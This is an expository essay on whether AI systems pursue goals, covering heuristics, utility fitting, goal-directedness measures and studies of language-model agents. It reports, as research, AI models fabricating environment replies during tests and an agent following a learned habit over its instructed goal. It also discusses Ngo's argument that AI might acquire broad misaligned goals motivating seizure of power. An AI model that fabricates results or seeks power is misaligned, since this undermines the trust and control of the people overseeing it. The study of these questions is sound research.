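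Checking the university and the trade fair as well would not have changed the answer, if the cues are independent. The cue that favours B has a validity of 80%, which amounts to odds of 4 to 1. The university gives odds of 7 to 3 in favour of A and the trade fair 3 to 2, which multiply to 3.5 to 1, so B is still slightly more likely to be larger. Simply counting cues would give the answer A, because it ignores how much the cues differ in strength.

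Take-the-best can choose the less likely answer. If only A had a football team and B had the other three features, it would choose A on odds of 9 to 1, even though the three cues for B, if independent, would multiply to 14 to 1. But cues often overlap in real data. If state capitals usually have universities and trade fairs, the three cues together are worth less than 14 to 1, and the single best cue may be the better guide.

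Take-the-best is usually compared with multiple regression, a statistical method that gives every cue a weight, chosen to fit the known cities as closely as possible, and adds the weights up. If the weights were 8, 4, 2 and 1, each would exceed the sum of all the later ones, and regression would always give the same answer as take-the-best. With other weights the two can give different answers, and they are then compared by how many mistakes each makes.

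In 1996, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with regression using German cities and simulated people who knew only some of the facts, and take-the-best matched regression. In 1999 they and Jean Czerlinski extended the comparison to twenty data sets on varied subjects. Regression was slightly more accurate on the data used to set the weights, but take-the-best was slightly more accurate on new data and looked up fewer cues. With few examples, regression adjusts its weights partly to chance patterns in the sample, whereas take-the-best learns only the order of the cues. The results are a real success for a rule that ignores most of the evidence, but they would be more impressive against statistical methods that guard against fitting chance patterns, for instance by penalising large weights.

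### Choosing the right heuristic

Take-the-best suits problems in which one cue outweighs the rest, while counting cues suits problems in which the cues are about equally good. Critics object that Gigerenzer and his colleagues explain how each heuristic works but not how the mind chooses among them. If the mind had to analyse the problem first to find out which heuristic would be accurate, the heuristics would no longer save it much effort. If it used another heuristic to choose, it would need a way to choose that heuristic too.

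One reply is that the situation often limits which heuristics a person can use. Someone who has heard of only one of two cities can guess that it is the larger one, but someone who has heard of both cannot use that rule, and someone who knows no facts about either cannot use take-the-best. Another reply is that people learn from feedback which heuristics have given good answers in a kind of situation and become more likely to use them there again, so they don't have to calculate in advance which is best.

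Learning from feedback stops the regress, but it relies on new situations resembling old ones. The maze network also learned from reward when to head for the corner, and it kept doing so after the cheese had moved. The learner must also work out which situations are of the same kind, because feedback from one case helps only if the learner groups it with the right others. Learning therefore partly answers the objection, mostly for environments that are stable and give frequent feedback.

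### Purpose without a part that represents it

In Brooks's robot, Pathplan holds a destination, but no module represents the purpose of exploring a building without hitting anything. Describing the robot as having that purpose still predicts much of what it does. Take-the-best usually identifies the larger of two cities without estimating the population of either. Minsky's child would be another example if Minsky's theory were right, but so far only the tower-building has worked in a machine. Purposeful behaviour can therefore arise even when no part represents the overall purpose, whether or not the whole has a goal.

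But the arbitration must suit the environment. Brooks acknowledged that his robot could fail if an object moved fast enough or a room was very cluttered. An order of cues learned from German cities would do badly in the United States, where many state capitals are smaller than other cities nearby. Designers can rewire a layer or reorder the cues because they know where the arbitration is. Training fits a network's arbitration to the situations it covers, and researchers have to find that arbitration before they can correct it.

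## Whether a system of many mechanisms can have a goal

A network may have a goal even if many narrow rules produce its behaviour. Brooks's robot suggests this, because it explored buildings without any module that represented that purpose. Whether such a network does have a goal depends on what having one requires. Some philosophers and computer scientists look only at behaviour, while others also consider the process that produces it.

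### Goals as patterns in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett said that people take the *intentional stance* towards a system when they predict its behaviour by working out what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do. A chess player who knows nothing about a computer's program does this when she expects it to protect its queen. Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that, for Dennett, any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming it will behave rationally.

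In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compared beliefs and desires to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is not one of its parts, yet it helps predict when the chair will tip over. In his view, a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete list of the data.

Suppose the delivery robot passes 1,000 junctions with two exits each. Listing its turns takes 1,000 bits, one per junction. Someone with a map of the building could instead write "it takes the shortest route to the depot" and list the exceptions, using about 10 bits to identify each junction. With 20 exceptions, this takes about 200 bits plus one short sentence, so the goal captures a real pattern. With 100 exceptions, listing them this way takes about 1,000 bits, so stating the goal no longer shortens the description.

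This test does not depend on how many mechanisms choose the turns, so the robot with forty separate parts passes it as easily as a robot with a single planner if both reach the depot. If two different goals predicted a system's behaviour equally well in every situation, Dennett would say that no deeper fact determines which one it has.

The test is very permissive, since even a thermostat can pass as a system that wants the room at 20 degrees. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter "unity condition" in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. It allows talk of beliefs and desires only where such talk unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. A single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so attributing a desire to it adds nothing. The forty-part robot reads a sign in one corridor and avoids a ramp in another, and these episodes have little in common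 except that both bring it closer to the depot. By Bennett's rule, a variety of mechanisms is therefore a reason to speak of a goal.

### A machine that looks up every answer

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, defended *psychologism*, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and still differ in whether their behaviour is intelligent.

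His main example is a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each later remark, it finds one that begins with the whole conversation so far and again prints the next line. The machine converses as well as a person, but it only looks up lines that its programmers wrote.

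Nobody could build this machine, because if the judge had 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from in each of 40 turns, it would have to store 10¹²⁰ conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle, because he is objecting to a definition of intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal process, shows this.

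Block's argument concerns intelligence, but it could also be made about goals. A table listing the correct turn for every junction and every position of the depot would bring the robot to the depot, though it seems odd to say that the table wants to get there. But it wouldn't follow that a system of many heuristics has no goal. The table has a separate entry for every input, whereas the rules in Othello-GPT apply to games that the network has never seen. The Sokoban network combines many small local filters into a procedure that corrects its own plans. Someone who agrees with Block still has to ask what the mechanisms do together, which can't be learned by counting them.

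### One utility function for two targets

The maze agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. A single utility function can produce this kind of switch. Suppose cheese is worth 10, the corner is worth 7, each step subtracts 1, and the game ends when the agent reaches either. In all three invented mazes in the table, the corner is 5 steps away, so going there yields 7 − 5 = 2.

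| Maze | Steps to cheese | Straight-line distance to cheese | Utility of going to the cheese | Utility of going to the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The mouse should go to the cheese in maze A and to the corner in maze B. The two options are equally good when the cheese is 8 steps away. The mouse has the same preferences in both mazes, though an observer might describe it as having a cheese drive that becomes active at short range.

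Maze C has a wall between the mouse and the cheese, so the path is as long as in maze B although the cheese is much closer in a straight line. If the mouse goes to the cheese in C but to the corner in B, this utility function can't explain the difference, whatever its three numbers are, because any function that depends only on the target reached and the number of steps gives the same answer in both mazes. This is why it matters whether straight-line distance affected the real maze agent. The evidence that it did was weak.

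Even a clear effect would not prove that the mouse has two goals. A mouse with the utility function above might misjudge a path's length by using the straight-line distance. It would then expect to reach the cheese in maze C after 3 steps, for a utility of 7, and set off towards it. To rule this out, researchers could show the mouse the same maze many times and check whether it learns the path's true length.

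One function that fits all the choices does not show that there is one mechanism either. The total utility in the example is

U = 10 × (cheese reached) + 7 × (corner reached) − (steps taken)

Three separate parts could each compute one of these terms, and a fourth could add them up. As long as the weights 10, 7 and 1 stay fixed, the mouse makes the same choices as a mouse with a single stored utility function. Separate drives and a single goal of this kind lead to different choices only if the drives' relative weights change with features of the situation that the goal ignores.

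### Some utility function fits any behaviour

One could still explain the behavior in maze C with a single goal by adding a term for straight-line distance to the utility function. Rohin Shah, lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, pointed out that this kind of fix always works. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that whatever a system does, some utility function rates that exact history above every other. For example, the function could assign 1 to the actual sequence of events and 0 to all alternatives, in which case even a creature that only twitches would be maximizing its utility perfectly.

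So the fact that a system maximizes some utility function is not evidence that it pursues a goal, and finding many heuristics in it can never show that no utility function fits. A function over whole histories also predicts nothing, because nobody can write it down until the history is over. It is more useful to test whether a function that depends on a few outcomes predicts choices it was not designed to fit. The function in the mouse example passes part of this test if researchers set its numbers using half the mazes and it then predicts the mouse's choices in the other half.

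### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function U than by guessing at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

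Here π is the system's actual policy, s is what the system observes before a decision, d is the option it takes and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all its decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system acts. The policy π′ is a model of something that pursues U. Since real agents make mistakes, there is one such model for every level of competence. Each is the most random policy that achieves its level, which avoids assuming anything further about the agent. For a single decision, the models have the form

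π′(d | s) = exp(β × EU(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × EU(d′, s))

where EU is expected utility and the sum covers all the options d′. A β of 0 gives random choices, and a very large β gives nearly perfect ones.

MacDermott and colleagues apply this to a mouse that sees cheese on one side and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it misses. The best model has β = log 2 and also gives an 80% chance that the mouse moves towards the cheese. Its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log(1/2) = −0.69 for a random guess, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because the measure also counts reliably minimizing U as evidence of goal-directedness.

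The MEG depends heavily on the choice of utility function. Suppose half of a set of mazes are like A and half like B, and the mouse goes to the cheese in every A and to the corner in every B. If U counts only the cheese, the best model gives the cheese a probability of one half in both mazes, and the MEG is 0. A researcher using this function would find no sign of a goal, even though the mouse's every choice is predictable. With the function that also includes the corner and the penalty for steps, the MEG is 0.69.

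Choosing variables too broadly causes the opposite problem. If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, which is Shah's problem again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the function depend only on other variables, such as the state of the environment, and mention penalizing complicated functions as an alternative. They treat the score as the evidence provided by a particular set of variables, so a low score does not prove that a system has no goal.

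The difficulty of the goal also affects the score. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a target area on a grid. As the researchers enlarged the area, the best policy scored lower for the goal of reaching it, because more policies do well at an easier goal and success is weaker evidence of pursuing it. A search over many utility functions still found a high score, since the agent always went to the nearest squares of the target area and so behaved as if its goal were to reach only those squares.

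### Agents as systems that would adapt

If we score a system on what it actually does, we can mistake luck for purpose. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Roughly, they define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences.

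In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips on ice and goes in the opposite direction from the one it chose. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone changes the 0.9 to 0.1, left becomes the better choice. The mouse counts as an agent if it switches to the left after having a chance to learn about the change.

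The definition also separates what an agent wants from what it uses as a means. The mouse should adapt if the ice starts to reverse most of its moves. But if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, a mouse that wants only cheese will stop responding to changes in the ice, because it cared about its position only as a means.

Most trained networks fail this test because their weights stay fixed after training, whether or not they work through heuristics. A typical policy from reinforcement learning would not change if its actions began to have different effects. If the command for "left" started to move the maze agent right, the network would presumably keep giving the same commands, and it has no memory it could use to detect the change. But training in the altered maze would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process together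 with the policy as an agent, but generally not the policy alone. They treat thermostats the same way. An existing thermostat won't adapt if the heater begins to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that.

This may also explain Block's machine, since its good answers come from the programmers who chose them. But the definition doesn't distinguish the depot-seeker from the light-follower if both have fixed weights, although the difference between them matters greatly when someone moves the lamps.

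Kenton and colleagues also show that a system can be one agent at one level of description and two at another. In a common training method, an *actor* chooses actions and a *critic* predicts the reward for each. The actor aims to choose actions the critic rates highly, and the critic aims to predict accurately. Neither has reward as its own goal, but together they adapt to whatever earns reward, and a less detailed model correctly shows a single agent that pursues it. Someone who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence its environment.

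### What a competent agent must encode

Brooks held that an agent can often do without an internal model. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment.

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what follows each action must not change over time. The agent receives a goal, such as "reach this room, then press that button, or else find an engineer", and chooses its actions without randomness. The *depth* n of a goal is the largest number of subgoals that the agent may have to achieve in sequence. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent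 falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, for example, it achieves every goal up to depth n at least 90% as often as the best agent.

Under these assumptions, one can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, just by observing which actions the agent chooses for different goals. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

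For P = 0.3, n = 101 and a perfect agent, the error bound is 0.065. The bound rises to 0.092 if the agent achieves its goals only half as often as the best agent. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate, so even an unreliable agent must encode an accurate model if it can handle very long sequences.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. For example, suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of pushes. The agent can ring a bell and then try to open the door on at most k of ten pushes, or switch on a lamp and then try to open it on more than k. The chance of at most 2 successes is 38%, and the chance of at most 3 is 65%. A perfect agent therefore switches on the lamp when k is 2 and rings the bell when k is 3. Because its choice changes at 3 out of 10, we can infer that the door opens about 30% of the time.

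The theorem does not cover agents that only need to achieve goals immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues showed that such an agent can perform perfectly even though its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Imperfect agents can also lack knowledge of rare events. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates. Richens and colleagues still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

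Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that choose partly at random, if δ is below one half, and to environments that agents can't fully observe. The second extension is less striking than it sounds because its goals refer to the hidden states, so an agent may achieve one without knowing it. Agents also aren't penalized for taking a long time, so after its first choice an agent can do as well as possible by moving at random. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the result false.

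The theorem has little bearing on an agent's own goals, because it assumes that someone else supplies the goals. It therefore doesn't cover the maze agent, which received no instructions and had only one reward in training. Richens and colleagues also stress that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A giant table that listed a good action for every goal and every history would also meet the theorem's conditions, so even a machine like Block's could have a world model in this sense.

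### Bargaining drives and broader values

A system that has several drives today might develop a single goal later. Shard theorists expect a more capable agent to still have several drives, which bargain with each other. Richard Ngo disagrees in *Value systematization*, his term for the process in which an agent learns to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. He considers this process the most plausible way for highly capable AI systems to acquire broad, misaligned goals that would give them a reason to seize power.

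Suppose someone values keeping promises and not lying, and comes to see both as ways of deserving other people's trust. If she can keep a promise only by lying, her two original values give her no way to decide. With the broader value, she can ask which choice would damage trust more. The broader value may also apply where neither original value did, for example to reading a friend's diary.

The two views predict different behaviour. Suppose a robot has drives to deliver parcels, avoid collisions and charge its battery, and a pipe bursts in its warehouse. If the robot acts on a compromise among its drives, it might take a drier route and go on delivering, because none of its drives concerns pipes. If it had come to treat all three drives as ways of keeping the warehouse running, it might leave its parcels and close the valve.

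One case for Ngo's view rests on *coherence arguments*, which claim that an agent, whatever it cares about, does best by assigning consistent values to outcomes and maximizing their expected sum. For example, someone who would pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A can pay three times and still end up with A. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* uses such arguments to answer Shah, who argued that coherence alone rules out no behaviour. But avoiding losses of this kind requires only consistent trade-offs. Drives that trade off at fixed rates, like the cheese and the corner at 10 and 7, avoid these losses without becoming special cases of anything broader.

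Simplicity gives Ngo's view some further support, since training sometimes replaces many memorized answers with one compact procedure, as in modular addition. The analogy is imperfect, because the examples in modular addition all come from one correct rule, whereas many broader values agree with keeping promises and not lying in familiar cases. Those cases don't determine which broader value the agent should adopt. The agent may also have a reason not to adopt any. If it cares strongly about honesty, adopting a broader value that sometimes permits lying would lead to results it now wants to avoid. It can instead follow whichever of its existing values is stronger at the moment, as people often do.

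None of the networks examined so far can settle this dispute. The maze agent's tendency to head for the corner weakened with more varied training, but this happened because the rewards were different, not because the agent worked out a broader value. A useful test would put a trained agent in new situations where bargaining and a broader value lead to different choices, without rewarding either choice.

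### Why the mechanism still matters

Even if a goal can be a pattern in behaviour, it is still useful to look inside the network, because observers see the pattern only in a limited range of situations. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score holds only for the situations in which they measure it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice takes them to different parts of the environment. A "spurious" goal may also fit well only because it coincides with the true one in the situations measured, as light did with the depot.

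Knowing how a network works can show where a pattern in its behaviour is likely to break down. "It wants every box on a target" predicts the Sokoban network's behaviour well on small boards and would lead us to expect success on large ones, but someone who knew that its activations fade along long routes would expect failures there. "It wants to win" predicts many of Leela's moves, but Leela's late shift towards safe play helps explain which winning sacrifices it rejects.

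The forty-part robot would show the same weakness. From its goal, we would predict that it will go around anything that blocks its way to the depot. But an engineer who knows that none of the forty parts can detect glass can predict that it will drive into the first glass door it meets.

Such knowledge is still hard to get for large networks, and MacDermott and colleagues consider behavioural measures more practical for now. They hope to combine the two approaches by letting the utility function depend on a network's internal activations. This could reveal a goal involving something the researchers had not thought to measure.

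## How consistently language-model agents pursue goals

A language model becomes an agent when a program gives it a task, carries out each action it writes and feeds back the result. Researchers can trace only a little of the computation inside such an agent, so they have mostly tested its behaviour. The tests measure different kinds of consistency, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

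### Using every ability for the task

An agent may miss a goal because it lacks the ability to reach it or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the score

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the agent's average result, R₀ the result of random actions and R* the result to expect if the agent fully used its abilities. (The measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues makes no such allowance for ability.)

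The tests take place in a text-based world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the agent must build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. To find R*, the researchers separately asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. A simulation then added such errors to the true heights and chose the two blocks with the greatest resulting heights. Suppose towers average 15 cm when built from two random blocks, 17 cm in the simulation and 16.5 cm when the model builds them. The score is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

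Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough to 1 that the difference could be due to chance. The most common problem was that models measured too little. Averaging 16 readings of an 8 cm block reduces the typical error from 0.8 cm for a single reading to 0.2 cm. Yet every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each block only once and built a poor pair of towers.

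In another task, the agent had to plan and build two towers of nearly equal height. The program replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. No model did the task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built as well here as when they only had to build. GPT-4o built almost perfectly when it only had to build, but it did no better than the others on the full task, so it scored lower.

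The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something general about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell far short of what its measuring ability allowed.

The score measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, but developers may also have trained these models to keep their answers short, which would discourage them from taking a twentieth measurement. All eight models date from before mid-2025. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, but these often made up the environment's replies. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

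### A useless key and a decoded map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with probes to study GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. At each step, the agent received a text map of a grid showing its position, the walls and the goal. It then reasoned in writing and chose one of four moves. On 7 × 7 grids, 97.3% of its moves lay on a shortest path, compared with 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. Walls had a larger effect than grid size, with the share falling from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes.

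The researchers then mirrored, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes don't affect how hard a grid is, and they didn't significantly change the agent's performance. A fixed habit like the mouse's preference for the top-right corner would have made the agent perform better on some versions of a grid than on others.

The agent did show a different habit when Arghal and colleagues added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Without a door the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the agent picked it up in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key (71.4% compared with 75.5%). Arghal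 and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the instruction in the prompt. If so, the association is a heuristic much like the one that kept Shah's agent gathering shields after the monsters were gone.

To find out how the agent represented the grid, they trained probes on its activations from just before and just after the written reasoning. Using activations from before the reasoning, a probe with one hidden layer identified about 75% of squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average but recovered the walls poorly. Using activations from after the reasoning, accuracy fell to 60%.

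Probes for the agent's next ten moves showed a related shift. The best one predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5% from those after. For runs of five or more moves, the activations from before reasoning gave more accurate predictions, though the probe got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, but that is easy to beat because an agent often walks several squares in a straight line. Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the emphasis from the layout and a rough longer plan to the immediate move.

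The researchers also checked whether the agent's mistakes made sense given the decoded map. For example, if the map puts the goal two squares too far left, a step left past the real goal is wrong on the grid but right on the map. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves were right on the decoded map. The researchers take this as a sign that many failures come from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

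This evidence is weaker than it looks. On a fairly open grid, two of the four moves often shorten the path, so if the decoded map misplaces the goal, many wrong moves will still fit the map by chance. Agreement was highest with few walls (88.4%) and lowest in mazes (37.4%), as one would expect from chance matches. The decoded map also predicted the agent's moves slightly less well overall than the real grid did (82.5% compared with about 87%). Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal improved the fit, but it also makes almost any move more likely to fit.

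It is also unclear whether the agent uses the information that the probes decode. The researchers replaced some of the agent's activations with activations from a grid where the agent or the goal had been moved. This had no effect when they patched one layer at the positions where the probes worked. It changed the agent's moves only when they patched every layer at once, either at the map or just before the answer. There is much stronger causal evidence that the Sokoban network uses the plans decoded from it.

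When the researchers hid distant squares until the agent came near, GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly and ran into walls. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, also backtracked and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Its written reasoning dealt with the current position and hardly mentioned past moves.

### A utility function fitted to answers

In the grid experiment, the researchers knew the agent's intended goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, instead tested whether each model's preferences fit a single utility function, using 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook or an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question offered two outcomes and asked the model to answer only A or B. The researchers repeated most questions ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders.

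Because the answers vary, the fitted model gives every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a flat in New York has an average of 1.0, a kayak 0.2 and a gift of $10 has −0.5, all with σ² = 0.5. The model should then choose the flat over the kayak 79% of the time, the kayak over the $10 76% of the time, and the flat over the $10 93% of the time. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs but only 1,000 numbers to fit, so a good fit on pairs left out of the fitting is a real achievement.

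The fit improved steadily with model size. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one in under 1%. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

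One of their findings is hard to reconcile with the idea of a coherent agent. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum later. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve, in which a sum A after t months is worth A / (1 + kt), and hyperbolic curves fitted larger models better. With k = 0.1, for example, $1,150 in two months is worth only $958, so an agent would take $1,000 now. If both payments are put off by two years, the $1,150 is worth $319 and the $1,000 is worth $294, so the agent would choose the larger sum. It would therefore plan to wait, then change its mind as the date approached. Exponential discounting never produces such a reversal.

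### Answers that change with wording and order

Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o chose whichever was labeled option A. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, because the model chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000 and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders treats "always A" as a 50–50 preference, and this improved the fit of the utility functions in many models.

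But the averaging would also help if models had a bias towards one letter, and that bias decided the answer whenever the preference was weak. In either case, the ranking is meaningful for outcomes that are far apart, while the order of the options decides the answer when outcomes are ranked close together.

Wording can also affect a model's preferences. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term rewards in eight scenarios. Some models' preference for the long-term option shifted by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while others barely moved. Mazeika and colleagues had found utilities highly stable across seven languages, different phrasings and long passages of unrelated code. However, their checks covered GPT-4o and its smaller version, and compared whole sets of utilities.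 Such a comparison can give a high correlation even if many close choices flip, because the model still always prefers a kayak to an asteroid.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a single model's repeated choices combine several rankings, rather than reflecting noise around one. For example, a model might rank three outcomes x, y, z in 60% of its answers and z, y, x in the other 40%. It would then prefer x to y, y to z and x to z, each 60% of the time. A single utility scale with equal spreads would predict 69% for x over z, because the gap between x and z is the sum of the gaps between x and y and between y and z. Mazeika and colleagues scored their fit by which option a model chose more often, and by that standard the single scale is right about all three pairs.

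*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests a stricter kind of utility function, in which an offer is worth the dollar value of the item minus its price, and finds that the models' judgments are inconsistent. The models judge offers on behalf of a described person, though, so the result is more relevant to their reliability as advisers than to any preferences of their own.

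### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Mazeika and colleagues averaged out the variation between answers before fitting a utility function. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, made that variation the object of study. They gave each model the same problem at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from one attempt to the next, as it would if the model consistently pursued the wrong goal. Variance is the part that changes. The main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the variance divided by the total error.

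The arithmetic is simplest for programming tasks, where a set of tests checks the model's code. If the code passes a test in a fraction p of attempts, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Here are three invented models with two tests each:

| | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
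| Model B | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Model C | 90% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

A and B fail equally often, but only A's failures are predictable. C is by far the best programmer, but it has the highest error-incoherence because its few failures are scattered. Error-incoherence therefore measures how scattered a model's failures are, regardless of how often it fails.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every task. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were, meaning that variance made up a larger share of the error. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared short and long answers to the same question. The long answers were more incoherent,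 although about equally accurate.

Long reasoning doesn't necessarily cause incoherence, since a model may write more on the attempts where it is unsure. When the researchers allowed models more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced it, because averaging divides the variance by the number of answers without changing the bias. For Model B, averaging five attempts would cut the variance to 0.05 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.17. An agent that acts in the world can seldom average its attempts, because it can't undo the extra ones.

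The effect of model size depended on how hard the question was. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion weights, had less error from both bias and variance. On easy questions, variance fell faster than bias, so the remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly and error-incoherence stayed level or rose, although this trend was noisy.

The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance, as if they learned the target sooner than how to reach it reliably. These networks made no random choices, so the variance is across 4,096 starting points rather than repeated attempts.

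These results lead Hägele and colleagues to expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. This is a large extrapolation from exam questions and unit tests. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical blog post, objects that the paper switches between the technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary one, which have little to do with each other. The version of the paper that uses the term "error-incoherence" partly addresses this objection. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a hypothesis unrelated to the models could explain the same results, and *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the paper's single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

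Hägele and colleagues acknowledge what may be the most important limitation, which is that their tasks all had a well-defined target and, they believe, the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. For example, the errors of the agent that ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level would be almost entirely bias.

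### Tasks that take a person hours

One commenter on the critical post found it absurd that agents might be growing less coherent while the industry competes to keep them coherent for longer. The comment refers to the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

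METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

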